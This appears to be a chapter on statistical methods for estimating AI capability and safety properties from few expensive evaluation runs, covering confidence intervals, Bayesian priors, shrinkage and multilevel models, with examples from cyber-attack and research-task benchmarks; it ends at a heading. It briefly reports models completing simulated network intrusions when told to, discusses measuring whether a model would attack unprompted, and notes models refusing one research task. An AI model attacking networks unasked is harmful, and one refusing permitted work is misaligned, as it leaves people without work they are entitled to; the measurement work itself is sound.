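# Estimating AI capability and safety properties from a few costly evaluations

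## What is being estimated, and why direct tests are few

AI evaluation measures what an artificial intelligence system can do and how it behaves. Many evaluations are quick. For example, a program can put thousands of exam questions to a language model and mark the answers within an hour. Others need a specialist's working day, a group of human volunteers or several days of computing for each result, so evaluators end up with only a handful of results.

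Suppose an evaluator can afford 20 runs of one long task, say breaking into a simulated company network, and must then tell a government how capable the system is. The system succeeds in 6 runs, a rate of 30%, but another 20 runs could easily have produced 4 successes or 9. The government mainly wants to know how often the system would succeed on other networks, with a larger budget, or against people who defend themselves. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026), a Stanford textbook, therefore treats evaluation as a problem of inference, in which the evaluator uses observed responses to estimate a property that nobody can observe directly.

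A *ground-truth evaluation* is the most trusted available measurement of a property, and is usually slow or expensive. Here it is a complete run on the simulated network. An *item* is one task or question in a test. The *system* is the model as tested, including its settings, tools and surrounding software. A *proxy* is a faster or less expensive measurement that stands in for the ground truth, such as a grade from another AI model. The *target quantity* is the exact number the evaluator wants, defined for a specific population of tasks, system settings and conditions.

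Evaluators often don't fully state what they are estimating. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives a complete statement. AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% chance of success on cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate assumes AISI's own test software, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), and tasks similar to those in AISI's collection. Each of these conditions affects the estimate. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the task length for the most advanced models from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI also has a simulated network, "The Last Ones", that no model completed with fewer than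 30 million tokens. An evaluator who ran it 20 times with a limit of 10 million would probably have recorded 20 failures that mostly reflected the limit.

### What a direct test costs

Human labour is often the largest cost of an evaluation. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems design machine-learning experiments and draw conclusions from them. On each of eight tasks, a human expert or a model could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, with salary at $119 an hour, while a run of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282. At those prices, 20 runs would cost about $182,000 with experts and $5,600 with the model. The expert runs are hard to omit because models are scored against people. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best attempt on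 each task as the standard, so one stronger recruit could have lowered every model's result on a task.

Grading can take as long as the work itself. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Grading the 220 tasks in the published subset once therefore takes more than 220 hours of specialist time. An automatic grader used as a proxy agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Those rates are close, but the 66% figure does not show whether the automatic grader's mistakes favour AI systems. Some properties can be measured directly only in trials with human participants, such as whether an AI system helps novices with laboratory work in biology.

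Long runs by AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, are expensive even when no human takes part. For example, the PaperBench evaluation requires an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from Hugging Face's community pages, estimates that attempting all 20 once costs about $9,500. The estimate allows $400 per paper in fees for OpenAI's o1, an older model, and $66 per paper for another model to grade the attempt. Eight attempts at each paper, which would show how consistent the agent is, would cost more than $75,000.

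Prices also vary a good deal between systems. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which compares agents on long AI research tasks, reports a mean cost per task of $89.9 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $16.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the same budget would buy more than five times as many runs of GPT-5.5. The two systems' best scores over three attempts were close, at 0.790 and 0.772.

Some evaluators accept a single attempt per item. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 working hours, so a full evaluation can cost up to $20,400. In the benchmark's paper, also titled *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two conjectures.

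### The test and the tasks it stands for

A score on a set of items can estimate two quantities, and the uncertainty differs between them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed items in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential items similar to them.

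Let the test have m items, with k runs on each, and let pᵢ be the system's true success rate on item i. The overall share of successes estimates both accuracies. Its error variance, meaning the average squared distance from the truth, is different for each:

- for benchmark accuracy: W / (mk)
- for generalized accuracy: V / m + W / (mk)

W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which reflects how much runs vary on one item. V is the variance of pᵢ across the population of items. The additional term V / m arises because the evaluator might have drawn easier or harder items, so more runs on the same items do not reduce it. Because V / m cannot be negative, the interval for generalized accuracy is at least as wide as the interval for accuracy on the fixed items, and it is wider whenever items differ in difficulty.

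Suppose the evaluator with 20 runs faces a population of four equally common types of task, on which the system succeeds 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of the time. Generalized accuracy is then 50%, V is 0.10 and W is 0.15. The standard error is the square root of the error variance, so it gives the typical size of a chance error. It depends on how the evaluator spreads the runs.

| Use of the 20 runs | Typical standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
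|---|---|---|
| 20 runs on 1 task | 8.7 points | 32.8 points |
| 5 runs on each of 4 tasks | 8.7 points | 18.0 points |
| 1 run on each of 20 tasks | 8.7 points | 11.2 points |

Twenty runs on one network give useful information about that network but very little about networks in general. Spreading the runs over 20 tasks gives a much better estimate of generalized accuracy, but with only one run per task, the evaluator cannot tell a hard task from an unlucky run.

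The usual shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of all results by the square root of their number. For one run on each of 20 tasks it gives 11.2 points, which is correct for generalized accuracy and too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows the same pattern in real data. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 advanced language models on three tests. On one of them, the science test GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could rank such a pair on those questions and still have no good ground for ranking them on science questions of that kind. (A mixed-effects regression narrows the intervals further, at the price of more assumptions.)

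Two tests with the same average score can also differ in where the variation lies. The models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. NIST found that results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same question than results on the logic problems did, but varied more between questions. An evaluator would therefore want more questions for the table problems and more runs per question for the logic problems.

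All of this assumes that the items resemble a random sample from the population, which is often doubtful for costly tests. The mathematician Bloom picked the 68 Erdős conjectures from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. The 3% score measures performance on those 68, and we would need a further argument to treat it as a success rate for open problems in general.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

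*Capability* is what a system can do, and *propensity* is what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a task's demands and a system's capabilities are not enough to predict behaviour, and that this is most obvious with agents, in social situations and where safety is concerned.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a capability result. The testers told Anthropic's model to attack and gave it access to the network. In 3 of 10 attempts, it completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. A different target quantity is how often the same model would attack a network without being asked. Measuring that requires different trials, in which the model has ordinary work to do and could attack, but nobody tells it to.

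Whether an evaluator needs to estimate capability, propensity, or both depends on the danger. If a criminal might use the system to do harm, the criminal supplies the intention, so capability is the main unknown. If the system might cause harm unprompted, a high capability estimate doesn't show whether it would, so the evaluator also needs to estimate propensity. A low capability estimate can rule out both dangers if it is correct, because a system that cannot carry out an attack will not carry one out.

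Propensity also needs a different scale from capability. More capability should not make success on a task less likely, but a system can be too cautious for one situation and too reckless for another. Romero and colleagues therefore give each item a lower and an upper bound on a scale from −3 to +3, and expect the desired response when the system's propensity lies between them. When an AI model rated 8,374 of their items without seeing the intended bounds, it matched both bounds exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level on both for 83.2%. This tested only the items, which have not yet been used to estimate any system's propensity.

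A model's propensities can affect measurements of its capability. Claude Opus 5.5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight *TasteVal* tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data, which is reasonable for estimating skill, but someone estimating how much work the system would deliver should count them as failures.

### Error, belief and the scoring of predictions

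*Sampling error* is the difference between an estimate and the true value that arises because only some of the possible trials were run. With 6 successes in 20 runs of one task, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, and the 95% Wilson interval is about 15% to 52%. Halving the standard error would take 80 runs.

*Bias* is error in a consistent direction that more trials do not reduce. If a grader wrongly passes one failed run in ten, a system with a true success rate of 30% will appear to succeed 37% of the time on average, whether it is run 20 times or 20,000. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a score as the sum of true quality, systematic bias and noise; a larger sample reduces only the noise.

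A *prior* is a set of probabilities for the unknown quantity before the new results. In a simplified example, the true success rate can only be 20% or 50%, and records of similar systems suggest a 75% chance that it is 20% and a 25% chance that it is 50%. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed result under each candidate value. If the system succeeds in 6 of 20 runs, the likelihood is 10.9% for a true rate of 20% and 3.7% for a true rate of 50%. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the *posterior*, the set of probabilities after the new results. In this example, the probability that the true rate is 20% rises to about 90%.

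*Coverage* is how often the intervals a method produces contain the true value, and it can be lower than the stated confidence level. The simplest textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, should contain the true value 95% of the time. With 20 runs and a true success rate of 10%, it contains it about 88% of the time. Most of the misses occur when every run fails, which happens 12% of the time and shrinks the interval to the single point zero.

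*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the runs that a forecaster gives a 70% chance of success should succeed. Calibration alone is a weak standard because, if half of all runs succeed, a forecaster who predicts 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which runs will fail.

The *Brier score* also reflects how informative the forecasts are. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the run succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25, while a calibrated forecaster whose predictions are all either 90% or 10% averages 0.09.

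### Three gaps

Some of the gap between the available results and the quantity being estimated comes from having few trials. After its first report, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If the two versions had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger on a second simulated network, which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version never completed.

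Another gap arises when the tested cases differ from each other or from the case in question. *TasteVal* estimates that Opus 5.5 matched the experts with 2.3 times less compute, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute most of the uncertainty to differences between tasks, on which results often vary by orders of magnitude. They already had six runs per task, and six more per task would narrow the interval only a little.

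The hardest step is estimating how a model would perform in conditions that nobody has tested. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and do not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Another thousand runs on the undefended networks would not resolve that uncertainty. The evaluator needs at least a few runs against defenders, or an explicit assumption about how much defence lowers the success rate.

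## Combining a few trials with past results

Suppose a system succeeds in 14 of 20 runs of an expensive task, and earlier systems succeeded on the same task about 60% of the time. The 20 runs alone give an estimated success rate of 70%. An evaluator who also uses the earlier results would report a lower rate, and needs a rule for how much lower. The size of the adjustment depends on how uncertain the estimate from the 20 runs is and how much the earlier systems' success rates varied.

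### Intervals from the trials alone

The textbook interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. With s successes in n runs and an observed rate p̂ = s/n, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

For 14 successes in 20 runs, this method gives an interval of 50% to 90%. For 2 successes, it gives −3% to 23%, which includes impossible values. For 0 or 20 successes, the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found both problems in real results from a 20-question test of tool use (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*).

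Bowyer and colleagues also used simulations to measure how often each interval contains the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval came close to 95% at every size, as did a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, in which every success rate is equally likely.

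The Bayesian interval had an advantage in that test because the simulated success rates came from the same uniform distribution that it uses as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues instead concentrated the true rates around particular values, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, though the excess width shrank fairly quickly as they added questions.

The normal interval does much worse when success rates are extreme. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested it at 12 fixed success rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated evaluations for each combination of rate and sample size. Averaged over the 12 rates, the 95% intervals contained the truth this often:

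| Runs | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% |

Seven of the 12 rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, which explains much of the difference from the earlier simulations. With a true rate of 2%, for example, there is a 74% chance that all 15 runs fail, and the normal interval then misses the true rate. On samples of 15 results from real benchmarks, the normal interval contained the full-benchmark score 84.9% of the time and the Wilson interval 96.1%. The normal interval did better on this realistic data but still missed three times as often as it should.

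These are averages, and the Wilson interval's coverage fell to 90.8% in its worst single case. The coverage of the more cautious Clopper-Pearson interval never fell below 95%, but that interval was about 10% wider on average. Arawjo recommends Wilson and built it into evalstats, a software package for analysing small evaluations. The package gives no statistics for fewer than 15 results, so it would give none for AISI's ten attempts on "The Last Ones".

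The 95% Wilson interval has its midpoint at

(s + 1.92) / (n + 3.84)

and extends on either side by

1.96 × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

For 14 successes in 20 runs, the 95% Wilson interval goes from 48% to 85%. Its midpoint is 67% rather than 70% because the formula in effect adds about four imaginary runs, half of them successful. The evaluator in our example can use records of earlier systems to choose how many imaginary runs to add and what their success rate should be.

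### Past results as extra trials

The *Beta distribution* is a convenient prior for a success rate because it covers exactly the values from 0 to 1. We can describe it by its mean m and its *concentration* κ, which is larger when the distribution is packed more tightly around the mean. Its density at a success rate p is proportional to

p^(κm − 1) × (1 − p)^(κ(1 − m) − 1)

If the runs are independent and share the same success rate, the likelihood of s successes and n − s failures is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). Multiplying the two expressions only adds their exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution, with κm + s in place of κm and κ(1 − m) + n − s in place of κ(1 − m). Its mean is

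estimate = (κm + s) / (κ + n)

The prior therefore has the same effect as κ earlier trials, of which a share m succeeded. The estimate is a weighted average of the observed rate and the prior mean, with weight n / (n + κ) on the observed rate. The two have equal weight when κ equals n, the number of new runs.

*DIAG* (2026), a method for training language models on mathematics, uses this formula to estimate how often questions on each topic will yield a usable pair of answers for training. Its prior mean is the rate across all topics, so the estimate for a topic with only a few sampled questions stays near the overall rate. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) justifies reporting the posterior mean on the grounds that no other estimator has a lower squared error on average over the prior. That result assumes that the prior correctly describes how success rates vary, so an evaluator needs a defensible way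 to choose κ.

### Choosing the concentration

A Beta distribution with mean m and concentration κ has variance

Var = m(1 − m) / (κ + 1)

so an evaluator who knows how widely past success rates varied can solve for κ:

κ = m(1 − m) / Var − 1

In our example the past mean is 0.6, so m(1 − m) is 0.24. If past rates have a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance is 0.04 and κ is 0.24 / 0.04 − 1 = 5. The estimate is then (3 + 14) / 25 = 0.68. If the standard deviation is 0.1, κ is 23 and the estimate is (13.8 + 14) / 43, or about 0.65.

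| Standard deviation of past rates | κ | Weight on the 20 runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 80% | 68% | 49% to 84% |
| 0.10 | 23 | 47% | 65% | 50% to 78% |
| 0.05 | 95 | 17% | 62% | 53% to 70% |

With a standard deviation of 0.2, the past results barely change the interval that the 20 runs give on their own. Past results help much only if the earlier systems were similar to one another.

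Runs of earlier systems are weaker evidence about a new system than its own runs, so κ should not be set to the number of past runs. If ten earlier systems had 20 runs each, doing so would give κ = 200 and an estimate of 61%. Even if we knew the earlier systems' success rates perfectly, a standard deviation of 0.1 between them would justify a prior equivalent to only 23 trials of the new system.

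The standard deviation in the formula refers to true success rates, while past records contain observed rates, which also vary by chance. When each past system had n runs, the variance of the observed rates is on average

Var(true rates) + (average of p(1 − p)) / n

With 20 runs per system, a mean of 0.6 and a true standard deviation of 0.1, the observed rates will have a standard deviation of about 0.147. An evaluator who put 0.147 into the formula for κ would get 10 instead of 23, and would give past results too little weight. Subtracting the expected chance variance corrects for this, but the corrected estimate can also be poor. If the observed variance is smaller than the expected chance variance, the result is negative, and the evaluator can't tell from the data whether the systems differ at all.

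Another approach is to choose the values of m and κ that make the past counts most likely. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) does this for automatic grading, where the quantity of interest is the share of eight AI judges that accept an answer. For correct answers, the fitted concentration κ was about 2.5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 and about 4 on the science test GPQA. For wrong answers, it was about 14 on MATH-500 and between 60 and 270 on GPQA. When combined with 20 new trials, a prior with κ = 2.5 would get 11% of the weight, and one with κ = 270 would get 93%. Such large differences within one study are a good reason not to reuse a value of κ from another problem.

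Some forecasters fix κ in advance anyway. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026), which describes an entry to a prediction competition, takes m from public results and sets κ to 2. In our example, this gives an estimate of 69%. With a mean of 0.6, κ = 2 corresponds to a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between systems, so this choice protects against a misleading prior but loses most of the benefit of an accurate one.

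### Empirical Bayes and shrinkage

*Empirical Bayes* means estimating a prior from related results instead of taking it from an expert's judgement. The statistician Herbert Robbins set out the approach in 1956, as *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* notes. He saw that the combined results of many similar estimation problems can be used to learn about the prior, so it doesn't have to be known beforehand.

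Pulling individual estimates towards a common value is called *shrinkage*. Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that it can reduce error even without any assumption about a prior. Take k measurements, where k is at least three, with independent normal errors of the same known variance σ². Choose any value c in advance, and let S be the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and c. Then replace each measurement x with

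c + (1 − (k − 2)σ² / S) × (x − c)

The new estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the original measurements, whatever the true values are. The improvement is large when the true values are near c and shrinks as they get farther away. The theorem applies only approximately to success rates, because their errors are not exactly normal and their variance depends on the rate.

The theorem covers only the total error, and shrinkage can still make an individual estimate worse. Suppose ten systems get 20 runs each, and the true success rate is 60% for nine of them and 90% for the tenth. If the evaluator applies the prior with m = 0.6 and κ = 23 to all ten, the expected total squared error falls by more than half. But the tenth system's average estimate is 74% instead of 90%, and its expected squared error is about six times its value without shrinkage.

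This is a drawback for safety evaluation, where the exceptional system is often the one that matters. If the task is a cyberattack, shrinkage would improve the estimates for nine ordinary systems but understate the capability of the most dangerous one. We think an evaluator should report the estimate from the trials alone next to the combined one when a result is unusually high.

### Which past systems count as comparable

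The update treats the new system as one more member of the group that supplied m and κ. To check this assumption, the evaluator can ask whether they had any reason, before seeing the new trials, to expect the system to be better or worse than the group's average. They often do, because newer models tend to outperform older ones. The average of past results is then too low as a prior mean, and the evaluator needs to predict the mean from the system's date or its scores on other tests.

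The choice of past models for the prior can matter more than the new data. Suppose a developer's recent models averaged 75% on a task, with a standard deviation of 10 points, while all the models tested over two years averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The developer's new model succeeds in 3 of 5 runs. A prior based on the developer's recent models gives an estimate of 72%, and one based on all the models gives 50%. With 12 successes in 20 runs, the same success rate, the estimates are 67% and 56%. More runs reduce the disagreement, but an evaluator who could do hundreds of runs would have little need for a prior.

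The narrow group looks more relevant, but it may contain only three or four systems, too few to show how much such systems vary. Even ten systems give only a rough estimate of that variation. Suppose ten past rates have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points. If we treat them as normally distributed and ignore chance error in each rate, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 7 to 18 points, which corresponds to κ from about 50 down to 6. Over that range, the estimate for 14 successes in 20 runs goes from 63% to 68%. Using a single value of κ leaves out this uncertainty. One remedy is a multilevel model, which gives κ its own probability distribution.

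Past results also have to measure the target quantity. AISI's results with a limit of 2.5 million tokens would make a poor prior for runs with a limit of 50 million, even for the same model.

Some evidence suggests that a small comparison group can be useful. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied how much less precise a 40-task score becomes when the tasks come from two repositories instead of being drawn at random from all 500. Using the results of 10 randomly chosen submissions, Qiu predicted that the score's standard deviation would be 1.27 times as large. The median ratio for the other 119 submissions was 1.25.

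The prediction was less accurate for individual submissions, a quarter of which had ratios below 1.13 and another quarter above 1.37. Qiu therefore presents it as a planning figure for a typical submission. We would also be cautious about applying the result to new models. Qiu chose the 10 submissions at random, not by date, so the test doesn't show how well older systems predict newer ones. The test also concerns the precision of a score, which may be easier to predict than the score itself.

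### When past results and new trials conflict

Suppose past systems give m = 0.9 and κ = 50, and a new system succeeds in only 4 of 10 runs. The combined estimate is (45 + 4) / 60, or 82%, with a 95% interval of 71% to 90%. The Wilson interval from the ten runs alone is 17% to 69%, which does not overlap with the combined interval. If the true rate were 40%, the combined estimate would need 450 runs to bring its average error down to 5 points.

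Bowyer and colleagues avoid informative priors partly for this reason. They accept that such a prior can narrow the interval, but argue that the information it requires is usually unavailable or unreliable, and that an arbitrary choice introduces bias. Estimating the prior from past results makes the choice less arbitrary, but it doesn't help when the new system is unlike the old ones. In that case a strong prior is more harmful than a weak one, because it gives a narrow interval around the wrong value, while a prior that is too weak only makes the interval wider than necessary.

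A strong prior can also determine the result of a comparison without anyone noticing. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) simulates two models on three question-answering tasks. Both models have a true accuracy of 50% on every task, except that model B reaches 52.5% on the smallest one, which has 200 questions. In the simulation, B answers 115 of those questions correctly and A answers 100, and they tie on the other two tasks. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero. With a prior worth about 4,000 trials per task, the interval excludes zero and correctly favours B.

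But the prior mean was 52.5% for B and 50% for A, so B led before either model answered a question. By our calculation, B would still have led by about 1.2 points if the two models had given the same number of correct answers on all three tasks. Longjohn and colleagues' example shows that a correct prior can make up for a small test, but the data contributed very little to the conclusion.

An evaluator can check for conflict by asking how surprising the new results would be if the prior were right. Under a Beta prior, the probability of s successes in n runs is

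C(n, s) × B(κm + s, κ(1 − m) + n − s) / B(κm, κ(1 − m))

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s of the n runs and B is the beta function, which most statistical software provides. For m = 0.9 and κ = 50, the probability of 4 or fewer successes in 10 runs is about 1 in 1,300. That is strong evidence that the new system does not belong with the old ones, or that something was different about the new runs.

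With few trials, the check detects only large conflicts between the prior and the new results. Suppose the evaluator distrusts the prior whenever a result at least as low as the observed one had less than a 5% chance under that prior, which in this example means 6 successes or fewer in 10 runs. A system with a true success rate of 70% would trigger the warning only about 35% of the time. If it succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, the evaluator would see no conflict and report 87%.

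It is therefore safer to limit the prior's influence from the start. The simplest way is to multiply κ by a fraction chosen before seeing the results. *Power priors* generalize this idea by raising the likelihood of the past data to a power between 0 and 1. Misra (2025), in *Foundation Priors*, credits them to Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha (2000). Misra also cites the *commensurate priors* of Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin (2012), which weight the old data partly by how well they agree with the new data.

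Misra's own proposal uses a "trust parameter" to set the weight of data generated by AI models, such as simulated survey answers. An evaluator who asks a language model to predict how a system will perform needs to limit the weight of the model's predictions in a similar way. The model can produce thousands of simulated runs at almost no cost, and counting each of them as a trial would make κ so large that the real runs would have almost no effect on the estimate.

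A fixed discount weakens a good prior as much as a bad one. A *mixture prior* can avoid this. For example, the evaluator might assign an 80% probability to the prior from past systems being appropriate and the remaining 20% to a uniform prior. The new results then shift these probabilities toward the prior that predicted them better. The table compares the estimates after 10 runs when the prior from past systems has m = 0.9 and κ = 50.

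| Prior | 4 successes | 7 successes | 9 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prior, κ = 50 | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| Discounted to a fifth, κ = 10 | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Mixture, 80% full and 20% uniform | 43% | 81% | 90% |
| None (observed rate) | 40% | 70% | 90% |

After 4 successes, the chance that the full prior is appropriate falls from 80% to about 3%, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the new runs. After 7 successes, the chance is still 74%, so the mixture does little to reduce the prior's influence when the conflict is moderate. Evaluators should fix the discount or the starting chances before the runs begin, because otherwise they could easily choose the value that gives the answer they prefer.

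None of these methods can show why the results conflict. The new system may be worse than its predecessors, or the evaluator may have set the token limit too low or used a faulty grader. If the evaluation was at fault, a mixture prior would discard accurate past results in favour of bad new ones. When the check gives a probability as low as 1 in 1,300, we would read the records of the failed runs before relying on any of the estimates.

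## When tasks, systems and settings differ

A Beta prior summarises all the variation among past systems in one number, κ, but evaluation results usually vary for several reasons at once. An evaluator who doesn't separate these reasons can mistake a hard set of tasks for a weak system, or treat 200 runs of ten tasks as 200 independent pieces of evidence. *Heterogeneity* is real variation in a success rate between items, systems or settings, as opposed to chance variation from run to run.

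### Sources of variation

Suppose several systems each attempt several tasks a few times. Some tasks are harder for every system, and some systems are better at every task. A system may also be unusually good at one task, perhaps because its training data included similar ones. Statisticians call this an *interaction* between system and task. Test software, token limits and reasoning settings also change the results. Even with all of these fixed, the same system can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

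A *variance component* is the part of the total variance that comes from one such source. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates these components for tests that AI models grade. It treats each score as an overall mean plus effects of the system, the item and the judge, all their interactions, and noise between runs. Systems and judges interact when one judge marks a particular system more generously than other judges do. Only adding judges, not items, reduces the error from this interaction. The experiment used three runs of each combination of system, item and judge, because a single run would not have separated the three-way interaction from noise between runs.

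According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the variance from items, prompt wordings and repeated runs shrinks as the evaluator adds more of each. The effects of the model, the scoring method and the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) do not. For these, the paper recommends averaging over several choices or reporting how the result changes with them. An evaluator also needs to report how results change with the token limit, because AISI's estimates under different limits were too far apart for an average to describe either setting.

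### What repeated runs are worth

Two runs of the same task share that task's difficulty, so their results tend to agree. The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures how strongly:

ρ = V / (V + W)

As before, V is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and W is the average variance between runs of one task. In the earlier example with four types of task, V was 0.10 and W was 0.15, so ρ was 0.4. If the success rates follow a Beta distribution with concentration κ, then ρ = 1 / (κ + 1).

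With m tasks and k runs of each, the average result has a larger variance than mk independent trials would give. The survey statistician Leslie Kish called the ratio of the two variances the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. For ten tasks with 20 runs each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 200 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent trials. If half of all runs succeed, the standard error of the estimated success rate for tasks in general is 11.5 percentage points, while treating the runs as independent gives 3.5.

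| Runs on each of ten tasks | Total runs | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.5 | 13 |
| 5 | 50 | 3 | 17 |
| 20 | 200 | 10.5 | 19 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50.5 | 20 |

However many runs the evaluator adds, ten tasks can never be worth more than 10 / ρ trials, which is 20 here.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a budget of 400 runs. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within tasks, four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of 10 tasks. This assumes adding a task costs no more than adding a run. If specialists need weeks to build each new task, fewer tasks with more runs may be a better use of the money.

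An intraclass correlation means little unless the evaluator defines the groups. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a group is all the runs of one agent configuration on one task, so a high value means the choice of configuration matters more than luck. Before combining tasks, the analysis subtracts each task's mean score. Without that step, differences in task difficulty would count as differences between configurations, and the combined correlation would be higher than for any single task.

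### Full, no and partial pooling

An evaluator who has results for several systems on several tasks can estimate one system's success rate on one task in three ways. *Full pooling* combines all the results and gives every system the same rate on every task. *No pooling* uses only that system's runs on that task, and there may be only five of them. *Partial pooling* estimates all the rates together and moves each one towards the group average by an amount learned from the data.

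Partial pooling usually relies on a multilevel model, also known as a hierarchical or mixed-effects model. For successes and failures, a common form is

logit(pᵢⱼ) = μ + sᵢ + tⱼ + uᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the success rate of system i on task j. The *logit* of p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). It is 0 for a rate of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about −2 for 12%. μ is the overall mean, sᵢ the effect of the system, tⱼ the effect of the task and uᵢⱼ their interaction. The model assumes that each type of effect follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with its own standard deviation: σₛ, σₜ or σᵤ. Software estimates these standard deviations from the data, whereas the simple Beta update needs a value of κ in advance.

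The standard deviations determine how far each estimate moves. Suppose one system's success rates on different tasks are spread around 50% with a standard deviation of τ on the logit scale. For a task with n runs and an observed rate p̂, the weight on the task's own result is approximately

τ² / (τ² + 1 / (n p̂(1 − p̂)))

If the system succeeds in 80% of its runs on one task, the most probable values for its true rate on that task are:

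| Spread between tasks, τ | 4 successes in 5 runs | 16 successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pooling) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 66% |
| 1 | 66% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 78% |
| Unlimited (no pooling) | 80% | 80% |

Doubling the spread has the same effect on the estimate as quadrupling the runs.

The interaction term determines how well the model can predict results for untested combinations of system and task. Suppose μ is 0, and other results show that a system is better than average (s = 1) and a task is harder than average (t = −1.5). The predicted logit is −0.5, or a success rate of 38%. If σᵤ is 0.3, the true rate has a 95% chance of being between 25% and 52%. If σᵤ is 1, the range is 8% to 81%, so the evaluator will have to run that system on that task.

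These methods predate language models. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), Corani, Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) by analysing their results on many datasets jointly. They report lower estimation error than the usual method of averaging each dataset's results separately.

### Multilevel models in AI evaluation

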